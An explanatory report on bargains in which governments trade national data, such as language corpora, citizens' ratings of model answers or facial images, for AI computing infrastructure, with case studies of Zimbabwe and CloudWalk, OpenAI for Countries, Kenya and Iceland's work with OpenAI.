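# Trading national data for AI infrastructure, and whose preferences shape the models

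## How text, ratings and tests shape a model, and who owns the computing power

In a data-for-compute bargain, a state gives an artificial intelligence (AI) developer access to national data or feedback and receives computing infrastructure, or access to AI instead. The data may be archives, a corpus of the national language, health records, or citizens' ratings of a model's answers. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Pure swaps are rare, and most contracts are unpublished. Governments seek these bargains partly for industrial reasons, since most countries have little compute, and partly for cultural ones, since the leading models may handle their languages or customs badly.

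Such a deal could alter a model through the text it learns from, the ratings that tune its answers, or the tests its developer runs. These are used at different stages of the model's development and differ considerably in what they can change.

### From raw text to a finished assistant

The models discussed here are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their first and largest training stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the real continuation slightly more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. Developers track progress with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. Kaplan (2026), the chief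 science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a gauge of how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

Pre-training largely determines what a model knows and which languages it can write. If the corpus holds almost nothing on Kazakh inheritance law, the model has almost nothing to draw on when a widow in Almaty asks about it. A model that has only been pre-trained also has no settled voice. It can continue a sermon or an atheist pamphlet, because the corpus includes both. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, because web pages contain both patterns.

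A model's voice comes from post-training, the later training that uses example answers, ratings and written rules to shape how the model answers. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. A program can check whether code runs without relying on anyone's opinion, but developers need somebody's judgement to score advice about an ageing parent, because no program can check whether it is good.

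Preference data records which of several answers a person, or a model standing in for people, judged better. Suppose a user writes that she has a job offer abroad and that her mother is ill, and asks whether to go. One draft answer advises her to weigh her own ambitions and decide for herself, and another advises her to talk to the family first. Ten raters compare the drafts and seven prefer the first. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on this comparison and many others until it gives higher scores to the kind of answer that raters tend to pick. The main model then answers new questions, the reward model scores those answers in place of the raters, and training shifts the main model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting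 model, because training too hard for a high score produces answers that score well but read badly.

The reward model generalises, which is the point of having one: ten people's choices about one job offer can influence advice on marriage or care homes that no rater ever saw. The three dissenters, meanwhile, leave little trace. Perhaps they were the only raters from places where families settle such questions together. An ordinary reward model receives the comparison without the rater's country attached, so it cannot learn that the better answer depends on who is asking. (The formula that pools the ratings has effects of its own.)

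Human raters now do only part of this work. Developers also write rules for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and a model can compare draft answers against these rules to produce preference data without human raters. This is cheap and fast, but it shifts influence from raters to the people who write the rules and to the judging model, whose leanings come from earlier text and ratings. A government that supplies its citizens' ratings therefore supplies only one of several inputs, and outsiders can rarely tell how much that input affects the model.

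Post-training can change a model's tone, refusals, stance on contested questions and assumptions about the user, with far less data than pre-training needs. It is a poor way to teach a language that barely appeared in the pre-training data. Raters can choose only among answers the model can produce, so if every draft is ungrammatical, they can only pick the least bad one. The usual remedy is to continue pre-training on more text in that language.

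Testing shapes a model indirectly. Developers use the results to decide which version to release and which faults to fix in the next round of training, but the tests themselves do not change the model's weights. Their reach depends on evaluation coverage, which is the range of languages, countries and topics on which a developer tests a model before and after release. A fault outside that coverage can persist for years without anyone at the company deciding to tolerate it. Averages can also hide faults within it. If a language makes up a thousandth of the text used to measure loss, and the model's loss in that language doubles from an ordinary level, the overall figure rises by about 0.1 per cent, and a small gain in English would hide the change.

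### Alignment and underrepresentation

Alignment here means that a model does what its users want within limits that the people affected could accept. AI safety researchers often use the word more narrowly, for a model that pursues the goals its developers intended. The broader sense suits deals between states and developers because it covers both users and the people affected, whose interests can conflict. If a landlord wants a model to screen out tenants from an ethnic minority, a model that complies serves the landlord at those tenants' expense. The definition gives a government no special standing, since a ministry that uses a model is one user, and the population it governs may be the people affected.

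Underrepresented users are people whose language, country or views are scarce in training data, ratings or tests relative to their numbers. A group can be underrepresented in one of these without being underrepresented in the others. Retired farmers in the American Midwest speak English, which has the most text online and the most tests. But a developer who recruits raters through online work platforms will find few of these farmers, so their views may hardly register in the preference data. Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Benin, has little text on the web for a model to learn from, although OpenAI has paid translators to put a standard exam-style test into Yoruba so it can measure how well its models do.

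The distinction matters for any bargain because each kind of data addresses a different shortage. An archive of old newspapers would not help the farmers, and ratings alone would do little for the Yoruba speakers until the model wrote better Yoruba. The phrase "relative to their numbers" is also harder to apply to small languages, because a model needs a certain amount of text to learn a language at all, however few people speak it.

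### Who owns the computing power

A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from another and run a third party's models, so location, ownership and use have to be counted separately.

Location is the most uneven of these. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 (GPUs are the chips used for most AI work), followed by China with 15 per cent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5 per cent and reports no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. The shortage therefore affects many rich countries, but it is far more severe elsewhere. Brookings, the American think tank, counts only 32 countries with AI-specialised data centres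 and puts Africa and Latin America together at 3 per cent of capacity. World Bank figures for June 2025, which cover the 500 leading supercomputers rather than AI clusters, show that middle-income countries other than China and India had 48 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of that supercomputing capacity.

The figures by country are a year and a half old, and companies have built a great deal since. The ownership figures are somewhat newer and show concentration rising. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds roughly a quarter. The ownership estimates, explained in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out,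 and exclude chips smuggled into China. Further up the supply chain, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Use of computing power is distributed differently from ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

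| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals are too wide to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A government that wants chips on its soil and a better model in its language may therefore need to deal with two companies, a cloud company for the chips and a developer for the model. Who operates the local data centre afterwards is a separate question.

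### What a frontier model costs

Training one of the most capable models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train and used 246 million hours on H100 chips. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date. As of July 2026, the record was about ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

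A leading model can be trained without a record-sized run. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a disclosure by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including post-training. A formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converts operations into cost. It divides the operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, which is its peak speed times the share of that speed it achieves in practice, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by the rental price. With their assumptions for pre-training (an H800 chip, 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), 10²⁶ operations cost between about $120 million and $560 million. The range is rough, since developers use various chips and reinforcement learning achieves a smaller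 share of each chip's peak speed.

The final run is also the smaller part of the cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. At Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, final runs took 12.3 per cent of $216 million, or about $27 million. Many governments could afford $27 million, but matching the leading companies would cost far more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

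### Why a state would offer data

Governments that want compute can offer several things in exchange, and data is often not the first. Chan and Tang (2026) report in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* that Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and that its government signed an investment deal in 2026, worth up to $10 billion and involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley". Quick permits are also surprisingly valuable. In a financial model built by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They conclude that governments able to shorten approvals have real room to negotiate with developers.

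A state with a congested grid and no minerals may still have resources that a developer cannot collect from the open web, such as undigitised archives, broadcast recordings, population-wide health records, or an organised group of native speakers willing to rate answers. Their value depends on what the developer already has. A million pages in a language the model writes badly could add far more than another million pages of English news.

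Some researchers also argue that data does a country little good without compute. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, treat data, compute and algorithms as three inputs that are all necessary, and warn that poorer countries weak in any of them may become dependent on foreign technology. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put a similar idea into an equation. In their model, a country's control over its AI models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the sum of what it gains by spending on models directly and a term θ × D × C. D is the country's data capacity, C is its compute capacity, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. Because D and C are multiplied, a country strong in one and weak in the other gets little from either. If θ is 1, D is 0.9 and C is 0.1, the term is 0.09, but raising C to 0.5 increases it to 0.45.

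Singh and Sengupta's equation, which makes a trade look obvious on those numbers, is an assumption about how control works. They did not estimate it from any country's experience. Full data sovereignty in their sense also requires exclusive domestic control over how data is collected, stored and used, so a licence to a foreign developer lowers D. Suppose D falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If the country gains real use of new computers and C rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the term still grows from 0.09 to 0.30. If the new data centre mainly serves the developer's customers abroad, C stays at 0.1 and the term shrinks to 0.06.

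Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the countries that host the build-out of AI infrastructure to shape who controls AI and what values it contains. Their financial model deals with where companies build and does not test that claim. Hosting gives a government legal authority over the site and some leverage over the company. But it could affect a model's answers only through text, ratings, rules or tests, and a developer can assemble all of those elsewhere.

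## What counts as trading national data for computing infrastructure

Plenty of agreements between governments and AI companies mention both data and data centres, but few of them trade one for the other. An agreement is a data-for-compute bargain only if it meets four conditions:

1. One party is a state, or a public body acting for it.
2. The state gives a developer access to national data, or to its people's feedback on a model, which the developer may use to build or improve AI.
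3. The state receives computing infrastructure, or AI access that stands in for it.
4. Each side gives its part because the other side does.

A state trades its data only if the other party gains the right to use it, for example to train a model. A ministry that stores its tax records on a foreign company's servers has not made such a trade, because the company holds the records but may not train on them. Feedback counts as data just as documents do. A state that organises a thousand teachers to rate a model's answers supplies something the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

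A country can receive AI services instead of chips in return for its data. Free use of a model gives it the output of someone else's data centre, which may suit it better than having its own. A service should count only if the country would otherwise need its own compute, or a lot of money, to provide it. A ministry's discount on office software that includes a chatbot would not count.

The hardest thing to establish is that a country gave its data in exchange for the infrastructure. A contract that released the chips only on delivery of a dataset would prove this, but outsiders rarely see the contract. Suppose a company would normally charge $100 million for a data centre, but charges $80 million to a country that opens its hospital records. The country has received a $20 million discount for its records, even if no clause mentions one. Someone who reads only the announcement of an $80 million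 data centre can't tell that there was a discount.

The data and the infrastructure must be linked in the deal, because otherwise any country with a national archive and a foreign-owned data centre would qualify. This requirement may seem too strict, since governments negotiate in packages and seldom put a price on each item.

### Arrangements that look similar

Data residency rules require companies to store and process certain data inside a country. Russia has had such a rule for its citizens' personal data since 2015. These rules can bring in servers, because a foreign company that wants local customers must rent or build capacity there, but they don't count as a trade because the state hands nothing over in return. The rules also don't determine who may train on the data. A company could keep every record on local servers, train a model there and take the weights abroad.

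Paid licensing comes closer to such a trade, because the state lets developers use its data. British ministers plan to license content from public institutions such as the National Library of Scotland, as Milmo reported in *AI systems could use Met Office and National Archives data* (2026). (The Met Office is the national weather service.) Developers would normally pay a fee, which the government could spend on chips, but they would not have to supply any chips themselves.

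Britain also has a compute deal. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht describes Stargate UK, OpenAI's British infrastructure project, as providing for 20,000 H100 equivalents, earmarked for specific public-sector purposes. This would count as trading data for compute only if ministers had offered the archives to get the chips, and there is no public sign that they did.

#### Data clauses in trade agreements

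A trade agreement can make it easier for foreign companies to move data out of a country without giving that country any computing power. One example is the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025), signed on 26 October 2025. Under Article 3.2(b), Malaysia must let data cross "trusted borders" electronically, with appropriate protections, where companies need this to do business. Its main text does not mention AI training or list any dataset. In return for its commitments as a whole, Malaysia gets a revised American tariff rate.

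Two other articles affect what Malaysia could bargain for later. Article 3.4 bars it from requiring American companies to share a particular technology as a condition of doing business there, except in government purchases, so a government that wanted to trade market access for a company's newest model would probably have to do it through procurement. Article 5.2 says the United States may consider Malaysia's security cooperation when it administers export controls, which cover advanced AI chips. This is the closest the agreement comes to offering compute, and Malaysia would get it in return for security cooperation, not data.

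In an annex to its trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American social media and cloud providers to pay a contribution, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*.

Musavuli (2025), in *Digital Bandung*, argues that the agreement puts American companies at the centre of Malaysia's digital economy and limits national control. The data clause only helps companies move data they already hold, and does not oblige a Malaysian hospital or archive to give them anything. Still, Musavuli has a point about leverage, because a government that has promised to let business data leave has less to offer when it later wants a data centre.

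rebuilding.tech's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI*, a proposal by Tim Hwang and Josh Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, would have US trade negotiators seek foreign data for training AI models. Negotiators would prioritize scientific, health and industrial data, and would seek exclusive access where possible to keep the data from rivals such as China. Hwang and Levine write that this "has not been tried", although they think existing agreements on data flows have probably already helped companies build training sets. The proposal offers partner countries closer ties and faster growth for their own AI industries, but no specific amount of compute. A negotiator could easily add a specific amount, and the deal would then meet all four conditions.

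#### Free subscriptions

Free access to a chatbot can produce a great deal of data. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper paid plans. The company may train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out. Each user makes this exchange individually, and the state is not a party to it.

An official who promotes an AI app does not make the government a party to a trade, though the promotion can make this less clear. Musavuli describes a Ghanaian minister promoting Google's Gemini app on social media without explaining what would happen to users' data. If a government instead arranged accounts for the whole population, it would be a party and would have received AI access. Whether this was a trade would then depend on whether the developer had provided the accounts in order to get the conversations. OpenAI does not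 train on conversations from its business and education accounts by default, so a government that negotiated for those has probably kept its citizens' conversations out of the deal.

### Zimbabwe and CloudWalk

The case that best fits the definition involves data on faces rather than language. On 26 March 2018, senior Zimbabwean officials attended a signing ceremony in Guangzhou at the headquarters of CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company founded three years earlier. The agreement covered finance, security and aviation, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Academy of Science CloudWalk to Export AI Technology to Zimbabwe*.

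CloudWalk was to provide facial recognition for a network of financial services and for security at airports, railway stations and bus stations. It would also help the government set up a national face database, as Biometric Update reported in *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*. Yao Zhiqiang, a research director at CloudWalk, told the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* that the Zimbabweans had come to Guangzhou with a "comprehensive package plan" that included infrastructure, technology and biology. *Global Times* has since deleted the interview, but Identity Week's *Chinese facial ID firm targets Africa* preserves part of it.

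In return, Zimbabwe would supply images of faces. Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into measurements and looks for a match among stored ones. Developers train it on large collections of labelled photographs, and software trained mostly on white and East Asian faces makes more mistakes with black faces. CloudWalk had to fix this before it could sell a reliable product in Africa. Yao said that Asian and black faces differed considerably in bones and features as well as colour, and that the software needed enough data to learn the differences, according to Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database*. Another employee said that the company was recalibrating its system for darker skin, as RADII reported in *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe*.

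#### What the deal required

Neither side has published the agreement. The most specific account of its terms comes from the US Treasury, an opponent of CloudWalk that restricted American investment in the company in December 2021 over its role in the surveillance of minorities in China. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, Zimbabwe had to send images from the new surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China so that the company could make its software better at recognizing people with different skin pigmentation.

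The Council on Foreign Relations' *Exporting Repression* describes the exchange in similar terms. It says Beijing presented the deal as a "win-win", with training data for Chinese companies and surveillance technology for Zimbabwe. It also says Angola and Ethiopia signed similar deals, but doesn't give their terms.

These accounts all include facial data in what Zimbabwe traded, but they differ on which data. The Treasury describes images from surveillance cameras, Quartz a database of millions of Zimbabweans, and a later Biometric Update report the photographs of registered voters. The difference affects how much leverage Zimbabwe would have kept. The government would hand over a voter roll only once, and after CloudWalk had copied it, Zimbabwe could do little if the promised equipment failed to arrive. Cameras keep producing new images, so the government would have to keep supplying them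 and could stop if the equipment didn't come.

CloudWalk would also have needed the government's help to get the voters' photographs, because other companies had built the registration system. According to Baker's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, Laxton Group, based in China, supplied the registration kits, and the American company Ipsidy supplied the technology for removing duplicate entries.

#### Whether the faces ever arrived

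Two months after the signing, CloudWalk was still waiting for a database from Zimbabwe's government and was training on data it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. The camera and network infrastructure was not yet in place either, and the upcoming election had affected progress, according to the same report.

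Later accounts conflict. In 2022 Biometric Update ran the headline *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*, but the article described the company as only "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. The article relied for the state of the project on Global Voices, a network of writers and activists, who expected the partnership to reach the camera and network stage soon. Biometric Update had used almost the same words in 2018. This doesn't support the headline, because either the project had barely moved in four years or the writers were repeating old news.

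Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality* (2024) draws on documents and on interviews and surveys with Zimbabwean experts. Travers considers it confirmed that the government gave CloudWalk huge amounts of biometric data, citing reports from 2018, 2019 and 2022. Two of the experts also described an exchange of data for technology, though neither seems to have handled the data. But Travers also cites research suggesting that the arrangement stalled after Zimbabwe asked for a discount.

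That part of the story has some support. Baker writes that the government realised what its citizens' data was worth to China and demanded a better deal. Hikvision, a rival Chinese company, then made an offer. A consultant involved in the negotiations said, "We were just giving away our data". This could mean that the data had already been handed over, or only that the original terms were bad.

*Capturing the Face*, Zheng's January 2026 essay, accepts that the transfer took place but traces the claim to Yao's deleted interview with *Global Times*, the main evidence that journals and foreign news outlets rely on. The 2018 report that CloudWalk was still waiting for the database also draws on Yao's remarks to that newspaper. An interview given while the company was still waiting can show what Zimbabwe had promised, but not that it delivered the database. Zheng also cites Chinese press reports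 from 2018 and notes that CloudWalk has said nothing since about what became of any data.

The evidence for the promise is therefore good, but there is only weak evidence that CloudWalk holds a completed national face database. Smaller transfers remain quite possible. Msonza (2025), in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*, was still urging the government to publish which AI systems it buys and deploys.

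#### What Zimbabwe received

Travers reports that Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former presidential adviser, confirmed that Zimbabwe had received facial recognition sensors from CloudWalk. Travers also cites a Zimbabwean journalist's report that the government was using donated cameras at airports, state facilities and border posts. Hikvision supplied some of these cameras, so it is hard to say how much equipment Zimbabwe got from CloudWalk.

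Zimbabwe borrowed to get servers, and at most traded its citizens' facial data for a recognition system that could run on those servers. The state telecoms company TelOne opened two data centres in 2017, at a cost of $1.6 million, as part of a $98 million network upgrade with the Chinese company Huawei. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) reports that a loan from the Export-Import Bank of China paid for the upgrade. A larger National Data Centre opened in Harare in 2021 with Chinese government support.

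It is unknown whether the data made CloudWalk's software more accurate on darker skin, because no public test compares the software before and after. Accuracy could also have improved without any Zimbabwean photographs, because the company's cameras use structured light, which measures the depth and contours of a face and depends less on its colour. Zheng observes that CloudWalk later stopped advertising the system's performance on African faces, at least in English, and promoted its ability to recognise people in masks.

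Better accuracy could have harmed the people photographed as well as helped them. It would reduce false matches, which can get an innocent person arrested, but it would also make it easier to follow an opposition organiser across Harare. Several of Travers's interviewees expected the government to use it that way. The government had signed the deal without public consultation or parliamentary approval, and Zimbabwe did not pass a modern data protection law until 2021.

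### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI's offer to governments is much better known than the CloudWalk deal, and OpenAI does not ask for data in return. It launched the five-part offer, OpenAI for Countries, on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, its programme for building data centres, and planned ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI would help a partner country build data centres on its own territory. These would support the sovereignty of the country's data and let it customise AI and use its data "in a private and compliant way". The wording describes the country itself using its data with OpenAI's tools. It neither permits OpenAI to train its general models on the data nor rules this out, so whether OpenAI could do so would depend on each contract.

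Under OpenAI's offer, citizens would get a version of ChatGPT customised to their language and culture, for uses such as healthcare, education and public services. Adapting a shared model to one country's language, laws and norms, usually without repeating pre-training, is called localisation. A national chatbot would generate a continuous flow of conversations, which could be more useful to a developer than an archive. The offer leaves open whether OpenAI could train on these conversations.

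Under the offer, OpenAI would continue to develop security and safety controls, including physical security for the data centres. In the same section, it expressed interest in working with countries on "global democratic input to shape AI". This would count as feedback under the definition if it meant citizens rating or debating how models should answer, but the offer gives no method and commits neither side to it.

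The country and OpenAI would also raise a national start-up fund, using both local money and OpenAI's. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate around the world, which OpenAI described as an investment in continued American leadership in AI.

That last part is the clearest statement of what OpenAI wants in return, which is money. The offer involves a state and promises infrastructure, but it includes no transfer of data, so it is not a trade of data for computing power. A country may have agreed to something different in its own contract, but joining the programme is not enough to count as trading its data.

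Leicht's analysis suggests why a developer might make such an offer without wanting data. He divides deals between AI developers and governments into three types. Some provide enough compute to do almost anything, as in the United Arab Emirates. Others provide a smaller amount for particular uses, as in Britain, and the rest mainly adapt existing software. In his account, developers gain a customer who finds it hard to leave, because a contract may require the country to use one company's models, or the hardware may run those models better than anyone else's. Data hardly figures in his reasoning. Leicht is arguing about business strategy and doesn't report what the contracts contain, but his explanation fits the published offer well.

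A government negotiating with OpenAI may therefore find that its data is worth less than it hopes and its long-term business as a customer is worth more. The main exception is data in a language the models handle badly. Iceland gave OpenAI text, ratings and tests, and in return got better support for Icelandic rather than a data centre.

### Kenya's separate agreements

In Kenya, an observer could easily mistake unrelated parts of a plan for a trade of data for infrastructure. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya, along with work on AI models in Swahili and English. The data centre is now on hold. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* attributes the delay to disagreements over electricity and financing, and Kenyan officials have acknowledged that the original design needed more power than the country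 could spare for a single site.

Kenya also has an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, which Hwang and Levine list among existing arrangements on cross-border data flows. In December 2025, Kenya signed a five-year agreement with the United States in which the US offered up to $1.6 billion for health programmes and the two governments agreed to share health data. Within days, Kenya's High Court suspended the transfer of personal medical data while it considered a legal challenge. Several other African governments have signed similar health agreements.

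The three agreements have different parties, and no published term makes one depend on another, although together they could look like Kenya sending data to America and getting a data centre in return. The data centre project involves private companies, one of them from the Emirates, and the announcements did not make it conditional on Kenya providing state data. The agreement on data flows covers the movement of data and supplies no chips. The health agreement comes closest to a real exchange, since the aid and the data belong to the same negotiation, but it trades data for money for medicine and health workers rather than for computing infrastructure.

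The health agreements are still relevant to any government considering trading data for compute, because they show that a powerful country can make access to data a condition of providing something a poorer country urgently needs. They also show that a court can block the data-sharing part of an agreement after ministers have signed it, a risk that a developer would have to consider before building anything.

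Most of the computing capacity now planned for Africa does not involve such trades. TechCabal reports that Cassava Technologies has a $700 million programme to install Nvidia-powered infrastructure across the continent. The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, has committed $100 million to the data centre operator Raxio. Loans and private investment pay for these projects. When 30 heads of state signed a declaration on AI and development in Nairobi in May 2026, they called for both more foreign and domestic investment and African ownership of data. A government that traded its data for a data centre would be choosing investment over ownership of its data.

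### How few cases qualify

Of the cases in the table below, only Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk meets all four conditions. This assessment relies on reported terms, because the contract is secret and it is unclear whether the data was delivered. Iceland also qualifies if better support for a language counts as AI access. Neither country is known to have received a data centre in exchange for its data.

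| Arrangement | What the state gave | What the state received | Training on the data | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe and CloudWalk, 2018 | Promised citizens' faces; delivery disputed | Some cameras; extent of the wider system unclear | Yes, the reported purpose | Press reports and the US Treasury's account; no contract |
| OpenAI for Countries, offer of 2025 | Investment in Stargate; no data requested | Offer of data centres, customised ChatGPT and a start-up fund | Not addressed | The general offer; few contracts |
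| Microsoft and G42 in Kenya, 2024 | No transfer of state data announced | No data centre so far; project on hold | Not addressed | Announcements and press reports |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement, 2025 | Freer movement of business data, among other commitments | Revised tariff rate | Not mentioned in the main text | The treaty text |
| British licensing plan, 2026 | Planned licences for public archives and other content | Normally a fee | Yes, under licence | Press reports of the plan |
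| US–Kenya health agreement, 2025 | Promised health data; court suspended personal records | Promised health funding | No known permission | Official announcements and the court's order |

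## Iceland and OpenAI: a country that supplied text, ratings and tests

Iceland gave OpenAI Icelandic training text, ratings and corrections from Icelandic speakers, and tests of how well the models handled the language. No other state is known to have supplied all three. Both sides have described the collaboration, but neither has published a contract.

Iceland has about 400,000 people, most of whom speak English or another second language. The government worries that they will gradually switch to English if their phones, games and chatbots work badly in Icelandic.

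### What Iceland had to offer

Iceland's work on language technology began well before ChatGPT. In 2014 the Icelandic parliament voted unanimously to address the language's position in the digital age, and in 2018 the government adopted a five-year language technology programme. The programme paid universities, public institutions and companies to build a large collection of Icelandic text, paired Icelandic and English texts, voice recordings, and grammar-checking software. The government released all of it under licences that let anyone use it for free, even in commercial products, as Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs explains in *The Icelandic Approach* (2024).

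None of this was expensive by AI standards. The ministry's *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) proposes spending at least 285 million kronur a year (about $2 million at the time) on core projects, maintenance, grants and administration.

Books were harder to obtain than other text because authors feared that copying would cost them sales and that models would imitate their style. As a compromise with the Writers' Union of Iceland, the programme's organisers agreed to cut contributed manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, add them to the corpus in random order, and leave out the authors' names by default. A 90,000-word novel becomes about 180 fragments. A model can learn vocabulary, inflection and phrasing from these, but it can't rebuild the novel or connect a style with a particular writer. The fragments probably teach it little about how a story develops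 over several chapters, and the arrangement doesn't stop a model from memorising a single passage.

In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies. They wanted to show how easily the companies could add Icelandic to their products, and they offered to help. Over the years Icelandic representatives have made this case to Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, with mixed results. The most successful meeting of the 2022 trip led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company.

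### Four answers and a correction

The collaboration started with ratings. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive, assembled 40 volunteers to improve the Icelandic of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes the procedure:

1. A volunteer gave GPT-4 a prompt.
2. GPT-4 generated four possible answers.
3. The volunteer chose the best one.
4. The volunteer edited it into an ideal answer.
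5. The results went into further training of GPT-4.

The choice in step 3 is preference data. It yields three comparisons, since the chosen answer beat each of the other three, but it doesn't rank those three. The edited answer is a demonstration, an example of what the model should have written. A developer can train on it directly, without a reward model, by making its words more probable. The developer can also treat the edited answer as preferred to the draft, because the volunteer evidently thought it was better.

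Editing also helps when all four drafts are ungrammatical, because a correction adds good Icelandic that the model did not produce.

OpenAI calls the whole procedure RLHF. The ministry uses the same name but describes training on "ideal Icelandic prompts and completions", which sounds more like training on demonstrations. Neither account explains whether OpenAI trained a reward model on the volunteers' choices, so it is unclear how much their preferences affected the model.

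In one of OpenAI's examples of a correction, GPT-4 was asked whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in a pram. It correctly answered that they do, but left the masculine endings off adjectives describing *vindur* (wind), a masculine noun. The corrected version fixes the grammar and spelling but doesn't change the advice. Native speakers with very different beliefs would have made the same corrections. OpenAI says that the volunteers also worked on cultural knowledge, but much of what they supplied was probably knowledge of correct Icelandic, on which native speakers largely agree, rather than personal opinions.

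The ministry did want the public to have a say on more contested matters. In 2024 it was preparing a campaign in which Icelanders would help identify toxic and biased text. It argued that technology companies should not decide alone what models should avoid.

### What 300,000 and 100 examples show

Before the work on GPT-4, Þorsteinsson's team had tried to tune GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. Þorsteinsson said the ability to produce correct Icelandic "just wasn't there with GPT-3". OpenAI contrasts this attempt with RLHF, which it says "produces results with just 100 examples".

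The model changed along with the method, so the comparison doesn't show that one rated answer is worth 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4 wrote much better Icelandic than its predecessors before the volunteers began, so the 100 examples may have brought out an ability that GPT-3 lacked. A fair comparison would tune the same model both ways and score both versions on the same test, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It also doesn't say what counted as a result, or how much GPT-4's Icelandic improved.

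The failure with GPT-3 is the more informative of the two, because it fits the pattern that post-training is a poor way to teach a model a language it barely knows. The figure of 100 is evidence at most that a small team can noticeably change a capable model. 100 examples can't be enough for good Icelandic, since GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes after a full round of the volunteers' work, and OpenAI went on to use far more Icelandic text.

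### Text, tests and a new vocabulary

By September 2024 Iceland had made more than 4 billion words of Icelandic text available to OpenAI. That is a lot of text for a small language, but only a small part of a leading model's training data. According to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, OpenAI used high-quality Icelandic text to improve GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, and used such text in every later model up to the time of writing. The ministry says the models made great progress as a result, particularly in understanding Icelandic and translating it into English. It doesn't say at which stage of training OpenAI added the text.

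Miðeind also built tests, known as benchmarks. The ministry says they guided OpenAI's developers and confirmed that each update of the GPT models handled Icelandic somewhat better. The tests also gave an idea of how much data a small language needs, and what kind. Those findings would be valuable to other countries, but the ministry gives no figures.

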